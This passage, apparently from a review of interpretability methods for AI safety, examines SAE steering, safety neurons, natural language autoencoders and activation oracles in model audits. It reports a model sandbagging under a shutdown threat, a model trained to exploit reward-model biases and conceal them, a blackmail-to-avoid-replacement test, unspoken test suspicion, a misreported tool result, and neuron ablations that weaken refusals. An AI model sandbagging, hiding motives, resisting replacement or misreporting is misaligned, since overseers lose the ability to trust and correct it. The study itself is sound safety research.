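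AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks the output for the concept named in the label. The table shows scores for Gemma 2 9B. ReFT-r1 is a single direction trained on labelled examples, and LoReFT is another kind of fine-tuning.

| Method | Scores from | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features, output score at least 0.0001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.325 | 0.401 |
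| Features, output score at least 0.001 | Arad and colleagues | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Features, output score at least 0.01 | Arad and colleagues | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Features, no filter | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Features chosen with labelled examples | Wu and colleagues | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| DiffMean | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
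| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompt | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that Wu and colleagues published. But Arad and colleagues' own run without a filter already scored well above those, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with that run, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

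The filtered scores also cover only the features that passed, while the other methods had to steer towards every concept. In safety work, the engineer doesn't get to choose the concept, so if the feature for nerve agents fails the filter, having features that pass for other concepts doesn't help.

### Do better labels mean better steering?

If the best-labelled features were also the easiest to steer, a team could simply use SAEs with high label scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE got an interpretability score, based on a detection test of its labels, and an AxBench steering score. The researchers compared the two rankings of SAEs with

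τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, so the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear link among those with several hundred active features per token. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the features with better labels within one SAE are easier to steer.

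Wang and colleagues also looked for a better way to select features. They amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its k most likely next tokens:

C = −(1/k) × Σ log pⱼ

They kept features for which C changed most, in either direction, without considering which tokens the feature promoted or what its label was.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
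|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The researchers report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the improvement in these figures is only 13% to 41%. Some of it may come from testing several groups of features for each SAE and keeping the best. Still, both ways of selecting features by their effects clearly beat no selection on all three models.

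SAEs with better labels don't benefit more from this selection. The paper reports a correlation of −0.069 between the interpretability score and the percentage by which selection improved steering. It claims that the link between interpretability and steering therefore vanishes after selection, but this correlation doesn't show that label quality becomes irrelevant among the selected features. If selection doubled every SAE's steering score, interpretability would have nothing to do with the gain, but the original correlation of 0.298 would stay the same because the ranking of SAEs wouldn't change.

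### The highest-ranked features aren't the best set

Changing a broad behaviour such as toxicity usually takes many features. Researchers often choose them by comparing activations on good and bad outputs and keeping the features that differ most. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four such rankings in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. Adding features helped at first, but performance then levelled off or got worse, which suggests some of the later features worked against the goal.

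Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with 50 chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150. They did this 32 times, and some of the mixed sets steered better than the top 100. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best of 32 similar sets will often beat a single set by luck.

Their explanation is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these score high and others low, even if they have similar effects. Liu and colleagues therefore supplemented the top features with others that had similar directions, giving these less weight. With one of the rankings, this raised the detoxification success rate on Llama 2 7B from 80.8% to 85.3%. Most of the other gains were below 2.5 points, and several were within the noise.

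Searching by label would have missed some of the selected features. One ranking's top five features for detoxifying Gemma 2 2B included "expressions of strong frustration or anger" and "explicit and vulgar expressions related to sexual activity", which someone searching for toxicity might well have chosen. The other three had labels about creativity in arts and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. Nobody tested these three separately, so they may contribute little, but the set as a whole worked. The ranking's features were also better for detoxification than a direction made from the raw activations, with a success rate of 73.8% against 70.8% on Gemma and 80.8% against 67.9% on Llama.

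### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. Steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but stronger steering sharply reduced its accuracy. Within that range, steering some features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature about opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up one labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered measured bias on all nine social dimensions tested.

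Other labels would have misled an engineer. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" sounds like one to turn up to reduce bias. But as its steering factor rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10%, possibly because the model paid too much attention to gender. The age bias score rose by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration itself changed them by 3.9%.

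Anthropic notes that its automated labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, but not the direction of the effect that steering the feature has. The experiments used noisy multiple-choice tests and very few features, and a small comparison found that prompting had similar side effects. So the side effects aren't unique to steering features, but steering didn't appear to give the more precise control that some might have hoped for.

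A single score can also miss damage caused by steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to suppress stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The steering worked in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the aggregate measures didn't show.

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things that steering should preserve. If a team steers a model to stop refusing harmless questions, the model should still write fluently and do arithmetic (general specificity). It should also still refuse to give out bomb recipes (control specificity), even when someone disguises the request in an unfamiliar way (robustness). Tests of general knowledge like Anthropic's cover only general specificity.

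Testing every feature for side effects takes many runs, so Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them beforehand. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two things:

stability = average of |cos(effect in one context, average effect)|

collateral = number of later features that shift noticeably / size of the effect on the output

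The predictions used statistics that require no steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, which features are active at the same time and which words the direction promotes. They ranked the features better than activation frequency or strength alone. On new texts, the features that Duan expected to be clean were more stable and had less collateral in GPT-2. They were more stable but did not have less collateral in Pythia-70M, and had less collateral but were not more stable in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit was partial.

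The most useful statistics also differed between models, so a team would have to steer a few hundred features in its own model before it could predict the rest. Duan's measure of collateral counts changes in other features, but a safety team needs to know about changes in behaviour, such as a model becoming easier to jailbreak.

### Refusal, forgetting and sandbagging

In an early safety test of feature steering, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) turned up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model then refused too many harmless requests, and its scores for factual knowledge and reasoning fell. The feature did affect refusal, but steering with it was imprecise.

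Unlearning, or making a model lose some of its knowledge, is harder to achieve by choosing features by their labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as steering in the negative direction and cite Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), who attempted it with SAE features. A mask that switches features off has to cover every feature that can supply the knowledge, and backups in the model may still take over. AxBench and the tests based on it only measure how well a feature adds a concept, so a high score is weak evidence that masking the same feature would remove anything.

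Removing features has had mixed results. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* reports that Marks and colleagues found gender-related features in a classifier that had learned the wrong rule, and corrected the classifier by holding those features at their average activation. By contrast, *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* reports that no steering strength on a "murder" feature brought the murder rate close to zero without breaking many of the model's responses. A classifier has a much narrower job than a chat model, so the intervention had less to damage.

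Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tested whether labels can help expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It normally got 58.6% right. When a prompt warned that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, it got 15.6%. The researchers steered the sandbagging model with 15 features, each at four strengths, and calculated

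recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

Five of the features had labels related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five had labels about expertise or accuracy, and five had unrelated labels. One label in the first group was almost a definition of sandbagging: "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, a longer account of the experiment, gives the best results:

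| Change to the model | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems" turned down | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…" turned down | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" turned up | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| A sentence telling the model that this isn't a test | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The researchers thought the sandbagging group was slightly better than the unrelated one but called the results mixed. The accuracies suggest a less favourable reading, in which steering disrupted the sandbagging without recovering any of the hidden knowledge. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, which this formula counts as a recovery of 21.9%. The model scored only 15.6%, so it must have been avoiding some answers that it knew were right, and any disturbance that made it answer at random would have looked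 like a partial success. With 1,000 questions, 26.9% is not clearly better than guessing.

Steering with a probe for test awareness did even worse, recovering less than 5%, so the labels weren't the only obstacle. The model had also been prompted to sandbag, and the researchers don't expect the extra sentence to work on a model that sandbags competently for its own reasons.

### Neurons found by comparing two models

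If labels miss the units that matter, a team can look for units that change when a model becomes safer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They first trained each model to follow instructions, then gave a copy of it safety training. They ran both versions on the same text and gave each neuron a change score:

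change = √( average of (activation after safety training − activation before)² )

To test the highest-scoring neurons, they copied those neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the model without safety training, one token at a time, as it wrote its answers. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, restored more than 90% of the safety improvement on the main test. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the Llama model's cost score (lower is safer) fell from 5.0 to −8.0, compared with −11.0 for the safety-trained model, so about 81% of the improvement carried over.

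Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers had picked the safety neurons for having the largest differences between the two models, so copying random neurons was bound to change much less. The safety training had also changed only the MLP layers, which made it more likely that a set of neurons would account for the improvement. Even so, it is informative that about one neuron in twenty was enough.

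A label search would probably have missed many of these neurons. When Chen and colleagues calculated which words the top neurons promote, they found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing about safety. An engineer who saw the label "closing brackets" would have no reason to add that neuron to a safety control. Chen and colleagues didn't examine what activates the neurons, so labels based on that might have been more revealing.

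The method needs a model that is already safe to supply activations for the 20,000 neurons, and it doesn't switch them off. About 15,000 of the neurons that matter for safety also matter for helpfulness. When the researchers copied these neurons' activations from a helpfulness-trained Llama into the safety-trained one, it became more helpful and much less safe. Copying in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. The two goals need different activations from the same neurons, so choosing the right neurons doesn't by itself prevent side effects.

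### Is the label or the feature at fault?

Two AxBench results suggest that the features are a bigger problem than the labels, at least for adding a concept. Choosing features that were much better at detecting the concept didn't improve steering, but filtering features by output score did, without changing any labels. At layer 20, the filter raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, not far below the 0.630 of ReFT-r1, which was trained for steering. At layer 31, the filtered features scored higher than ReFT-r1. So a large part of the failure comes from features that can't produce the concept however well they're labeled, though the filtered scores leave out concepts whose features failed the filter.

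Jørgensen and Hansen came closest to separating the two causes. They used the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", as labels for features in Gemma 2 9B. For each forum, they removed tags with few posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. Steering with these pairs came close to LoRA's level on AxBench for several forums, and was almost as good as prompting at bringing up the concept.

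Jørgensen and Hansen then gave the selected features their old Neuronpedia labels back. These features still steered better than random features with Neuronpedia labels, even when the researchers had selected them without the output score, so selection helped even without the new labels. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that better detectors didn't steer better. But Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best 50 pairs. A very close match between a feature and a topic may predict good steering even if a moderately good match doesn't.

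Poor labels also cause some of the failure. In experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, better labels for the same Gemma features passed the output test much more often. Better labels would also have given a reason not to turn up "Gender bias awareness". No experiment gives a single percentage for how much each cause contributes, and the split would differ for neurons, which are harder to steer one at a time.

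The engineer sees only the labels, which don't show whether a feature can steer the model. The output score can identify the features that do, and it takes only one short run per feature, so the engineer can check every feature that a search returns. However, the score only tests steering upwards. To find out whether a mask works, the engineer has to switch the features off and measure both the behaviour and whatever else the model is supposed to keep doing.

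## Are explanations good enough to guide an investigation?

Explanations can be less accurate when they guide an investigation than when they are used in a monitor or a mask, because a wrong lead wastes only some of an auditor's time. Auditors may also want to know what a model was representing at one moment, such as just before it misreported a result. Labels don't show this. Newer tools try to describe the whole residual stream at one token and layer, a vector h, instead of labelling single units.

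### From a vector to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced Anthropic's tool of this kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May. It consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible:

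error = average of |h − ĥ|²

Both copies learn from this error. The reconstructor learns to turn descriptions into more accurate vectors, and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors. The researchers report the result as

variance explained = 1 − error / average of |h − h̄|²

where h̄ is the average vector. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

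Untrained copies write nonsense, so the researchers first gave them examples to imitate. To produce these, Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that were cut off partway and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for this task "deliberately leads the witness". The verbaliser therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking.

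In one early test, a description captured something that influenced the next line Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Claude follows "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered Claude along the difference between the two vectors. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

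### A false detail can earn a reward

The training error depends on whether the reconstructor can recover the vector, which doesn't require a true description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. Similarly, "the man with the champagne" can direct someone to the right guest even if he is drinking water.

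Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this kind of mistake in a description of a text about Korean historical records. The description gave the title of a real historical source that the text didn't mention. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, and removing false claims related to the subject hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. A wrong title can apparently help the reconstructor find the right subject, so training may reward the verbaliser for including it.

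Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B independently. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured

grounding = reconstruction score before the change − score after it

The descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance, yet only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims had a detectable effect on the score. The test misses many effects. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if it missed specific claims at the same rate, the real share would be only about 7%. A good reconstruction score is therefore no reason to believe a claim that doesn't affect the score, though the claim may still be true.

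The two models could also develop a private code. In Dingeto's synthetic experiments, all five ordinary training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in Claude's NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. Readers can therefore read the words in their ordinary sense, but what these descriptions claim may still be false.

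Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Claude's verbalisers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text against the transcript, but claims about what the model suspects or intends are harder to check, and nobody has measured how often they are false.

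*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that, with more training, descriptions for Qwen3-8B became less useful on some tests even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training mostly made the descriptions vaguer. Vaguer descriptions contain fewer false claims, but they also give an auditor less to investigate.

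NLAs take far more compute than labels. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took 16 high-end GPUs a day and a half. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens for every vector, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring vectors before describing them, which would reduce the total to about 300,000 tokens with groups of 16. Averaging made invented results easier to detect when they extended over many tokens, but it hid a secret word that was detectable mainly at one position.

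### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs help an auditor investigate a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training documents included an invented academic paper about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the paper, reward models give those recipes higher scores.

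The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use tools. To win, the agent had to show in its report that the model knew its odd habits matched known biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents that couldn't see the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE typically had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none that connected them.

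The comparison is slightly biased towards tools that read activations, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals. They did check the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have recalled the invented paper from its own weights. An auditor can use a correct lead wherever it came from, but a verbaliser that remembers the paper might mention it even when the model wasn't using it.

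A low success rate can be acceptable if audits are cheap to repeat. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of finding the motive, ten audits would have a 75% chance of finding it at least once. If each had a 3% chance, ten would have a 26% chance. But a real team would have no grader that knew the answer, so it would have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

NLAs helped in only some versions of the game. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented paper, they often found the paper almost immediately, and the descriptions were close to a distraction. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits agents discovered.

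### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an early use of these descriptions in a real audit. It calls the tool an activation oracle, but the tool produced free text, as the later NLAs do.

An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in other languages. One user wrote about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. Descriptions mentioned Russian starting at the word "next", before the vodka appeared. An SAE feature for Russia became active at the same word, and the model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. Anthropic later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Those examples are the best corroboration of the three, because they don't depend on interpreting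 the model's internals.

In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491, and features related to deception made the auditors suspect a deliberate lie. They then used an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence each other and the output. It showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and relied on that more than on the tool's result. Descriptions mentioned deception only after the model had misreported the result. When researchers let the model write the user's next message, it asked questions such as whether the output was really 491. The evidence suggests the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. Without the attribution graph, the deception features could have led to a much more serious accusation.

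The third finding was that Claude often seemed to suspect a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test in its written reasoning, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader look for signs that the model believed it was being tested. They counted a transcript if any of its descriptions contained such a sign. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic reports signs of suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

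Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. The measure rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 benchmarks, though several differences were within the noise.

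These checks support the measure but don't rule out another explanation. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude and can recognise benchmark questions, so it might identify one from the vector and add the suspicion itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could make inferences beyond what the activation contains. If the verbaliser did add the suspicion, rewriting the questions would also lower the measure, even if Claude had never suspected anything.

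Anthropic separately tested whether suspicion affects behaviour by suppressing four directions related to being tested. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, but blackmail stayed near zero. This finding was useful before release, regardless of the exact rate of unspoken suspicion.

### Tools that answer questions

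An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it whether the other model is hiding something, instead of waiting for a description to mention it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, which took only 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B.

The wording of a question can bias the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed test scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses bias from the order of the options by asking whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and then repeating the question with the options reversed.

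Oracles can also answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations, without detecting anything a reader couldn't learn from that text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* controlled for this with two versions of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. The researchers found short phrases that appeared in answers to both versions, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations on those phrases. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly identified the missing information.

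In a broader sample, 49% of the oracle's answers were vague. On a small test of whether a user's opinion had influenced the model, the oracle's AUC was 0.60 and a trained probe's was 0.77, but the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples. When they steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle did detect the change before it was visible in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes addressing the known faults by improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers and tokens.

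### Would the answer change?

An auditor who has found strange behaviour needs to know its cause. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions help find it. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of wrong answers from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30, which shows that the names were causing the error.

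The researchers collected 1,294 such claims about Gemma, some true and some false. Another language model read each conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an activation oracle, an NLA, or SAE features with their Neuronpedia labels. The table shows the AUC for each combination.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE labels |
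|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims, so the predictor had to guess the connection.

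The predictor sometimes guessed wrong because of a plausible description. In one case, Gemma had copied the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", from a default value in an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that the default value didn't matter, although it had leaned towards the right answer after reading only the transcript.

These results seem to conflict with those from the auditing game, but the tasks differ. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training on a hidden behaviour often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a discussion of omelettes. An auditor can spot it without understanding how it affects the answer. Most behaviour that arises naturally has causes in the prompt, where a good reader may find them without a tool.

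Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether NLAs had produced hypotheses that nobody would have thought of without them. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the switch to Russian, and asked two older Claude models for possible causes. For each behaviour and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an audit should try asking a language model for guesses before it uses NLAs, because asking is cheap.

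NLAs may be more useful when the text doesn't contain an obvious clue. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model than the one under investigation may gain little from NLAs. A developer auditing its most capable model doesn't have a stronger model to use.

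### What a false lead costs

Prompt experiments are a cheap way to check many leads. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues took 10 to 15 edits and cost $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. If only one lead in twenty were right, a confirmed cause would cost $20 to $40. A harder case, such as one that requires searching training data, might take a person an hour, but that is still little time to spend on finding a serious fault before release.

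This argument depends on the check being independent. Suppose one lead in ten is right, and a check confirms 90% of the right leads and 5% of the wrong ones. Then two-thirds of the confirmed leads are right. If the check instead repeats many of the first tool's mistakes and so confirms half of the wrong leads, only one in six confirmed leads is right. An SAE feature that matches an NLA explanation is useful evidence, but both tools read the same activations, so they may share errors. Changing the prompt or finding the faulty training data tests the explanation in a different way.

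Some of the most important leads can't be checked this way. An auditor can rename a parameter and count the errors, but can't look up whether Claude suspected it was being tested. Generating the description again doesn't solve this, because the same verbaliser may make the same mistake.

### Leads that never appear

Missed leads are easy to overlook because they take up none of the auditor's time. Suppose a model's suspicion of being tested is detectable at only 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response. A random sample of 50 tokens will miss all 20 about 72% of the time. Such misses may partly explain why the NLA measure found less suspicion in the blackmail test than Claude expressed openly. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign of the suspicion in the descriptions even right next to the words that expressed it, so sampling more tokens wouldn't catch everything.

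Investigators can also miss a lead if they choose the wrong layer. In the auditing game, NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to choose, but a team auditing a new model would not.

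Descriptions can also cause an auditor to drop a good lead. When Claude Opus 4.8 used the NLA in the prediction test, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. It rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the fall wasn't visible in the overall score. An auditor who trusted the descriptions in the same way would dismiss more of the true causes.

Fluent text probably makes this worse, because a sentence about a model's suspicions is easier to believe than a list of features. In its announcement, Anthropic describes NLAs as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", but also warns that the descriptions can be wrong and recommends corroborating them.

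An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe, as is a monitor that raises no alerts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit would find an existing one 13% of the time, as in the game. Finding nothing then lowers the chance only to 8.8%.

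## When is a label enough, and when should it be tested?

A wrong lead costs an investigator a few minutes, but a wrong label in a monitor or a mask may stay in use for months, so it is worth paying more to find the mistake first. Testing a label is better than using it untested when

cost of the test < p·d·L − (1 − p)·a·V

Here p is the chance that the label is wrong, d is the chance that the test catches a wrong label, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong label. The chance that the test rejects a good label is a, and V is the value lost when it does.

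Suppose p = 0.4, d = 0.9, L = 100, a = 0.1 and V = 20. These numbers are illustrative, though p is close to the 38% of labels that failed Parkhamchuk and Payne's strict grading. On average, the test prevents a loss of 36 and loses 1.2 of value, so it is worth running if it uses resources worth at most 34.8.

That limit assumes that the team would otherwise use the label untested. With these numbers, using it untested has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28, so a team that can't test the label should drop it. For a team that would otherwise drop it, the test is worth at most 0.6 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 6.8.

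The value of p depends on how the team wants to use the label. Most ordinary labels for Llama neurons passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lenient input test, but hardly any helped a judge recognise a neuron's effects. So p could be low for a monitor and very high for a mask, even for the same neuron.

A weak test has little value even if the stakes are high. If d is only 0.1, the limit falls from 34.8 to 2.8. Good and bad labels then fail the test equally often, so a label that passes still has a 40% chance of being wrong. If d is 0.9, that chance falls to about 7%.

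### Two passes per prompt

Ablating every neuron in a model separately takes millions of runs, so researchers have looked for ways to find the neurons worth ablating with fewer runs. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) starts from the first word of a model's answer. A refusal usually begins with a word like "Sorry" and a compliant answer with a word like "Sure". The refusal gap is the average score the model gives to words like "Sorry" minus the average score it gives to words like "Sure".

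They then run each harmful prompt twice, once normally and once with the letters of a key word scrambled, such as "metahmphetamine" for "methamphetamine". Every neuron gets the score

importance = c × (activation on the scrambled prompt − activation on the normal prompt)

where c measures how far the neuron's output vector pushes towards the refusal words. If c is 0.5 and scrambling lowers the activation from 3 to 1, the importance is −1, meaning that the scrambling took about 1 away from the refusal gap through this neuron. A neuron that reacts strongly to drug names but doesn't push towards either kind of word scores zero. The score therefore combines a neuron's input side with its output side, which an ordinary label doesn't do.

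In Qwen3-4B, ablating the 50 highest-scoring of 350,208 neurons cut the refusal gap by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful prompts, ablating the top 50 cut the gap by 56.6%. Ranking the neurons took 32 runs on 16 prompts, and checking the ranking by ablation took about 150 more. Ablating each neuron separately on the same 16 prompts would have taken 5.6 million runs.

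The check is essential because ablating high-scoring neurons often has no effect. Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B, and ablating the top neurons had no effect on six of them, including arithmetic and factual recall. It also had no effect on refusal in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the top 50 neurons lowered the refusal gap by 30%, compared with 43% for neurons chosen using gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each neuron.

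A smaller refusal gap also doesn't mean the model will comply. Liu and colleagues ablated the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and gave it 520 harmful requests. In 296 cases, it replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. In another 96, the answer was unclear, and sometimes the model began the requested story or article. It complied only three times, each with a disclaimer. The neurons seem to control mainly how the model phrases a refusal. But the paper counts 12 of 14 refusals on the original prompts as having turned into compliance, so the conclusion depends heavily on how someone classifies the answers.

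### Ablating groups first

Ablating many units together also saves runs. If a group has no effect, the experimenter drops it. Otherwise, the experimenter splits it in half and tests each half. If only one unit in 1,024 matters, this takes 21 ablations instead of 1,024.

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) call their version MechaRule. They tested it on arithmetic and jailbreaks in three models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each unit is a single number in the output of an MLP block, not one of the block's hidden neurons. A unit counts as important if replacing its value with its average changes at least 20% of the outcomes in one of two sets of examples. They drop a group of units only when the upper end of a confidence interval for its effect is below 20%, because a small sample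 can understate the effect by chance.

The search used 2.14% as many ablations as testing every unit. The table shows how many of the important units it found.

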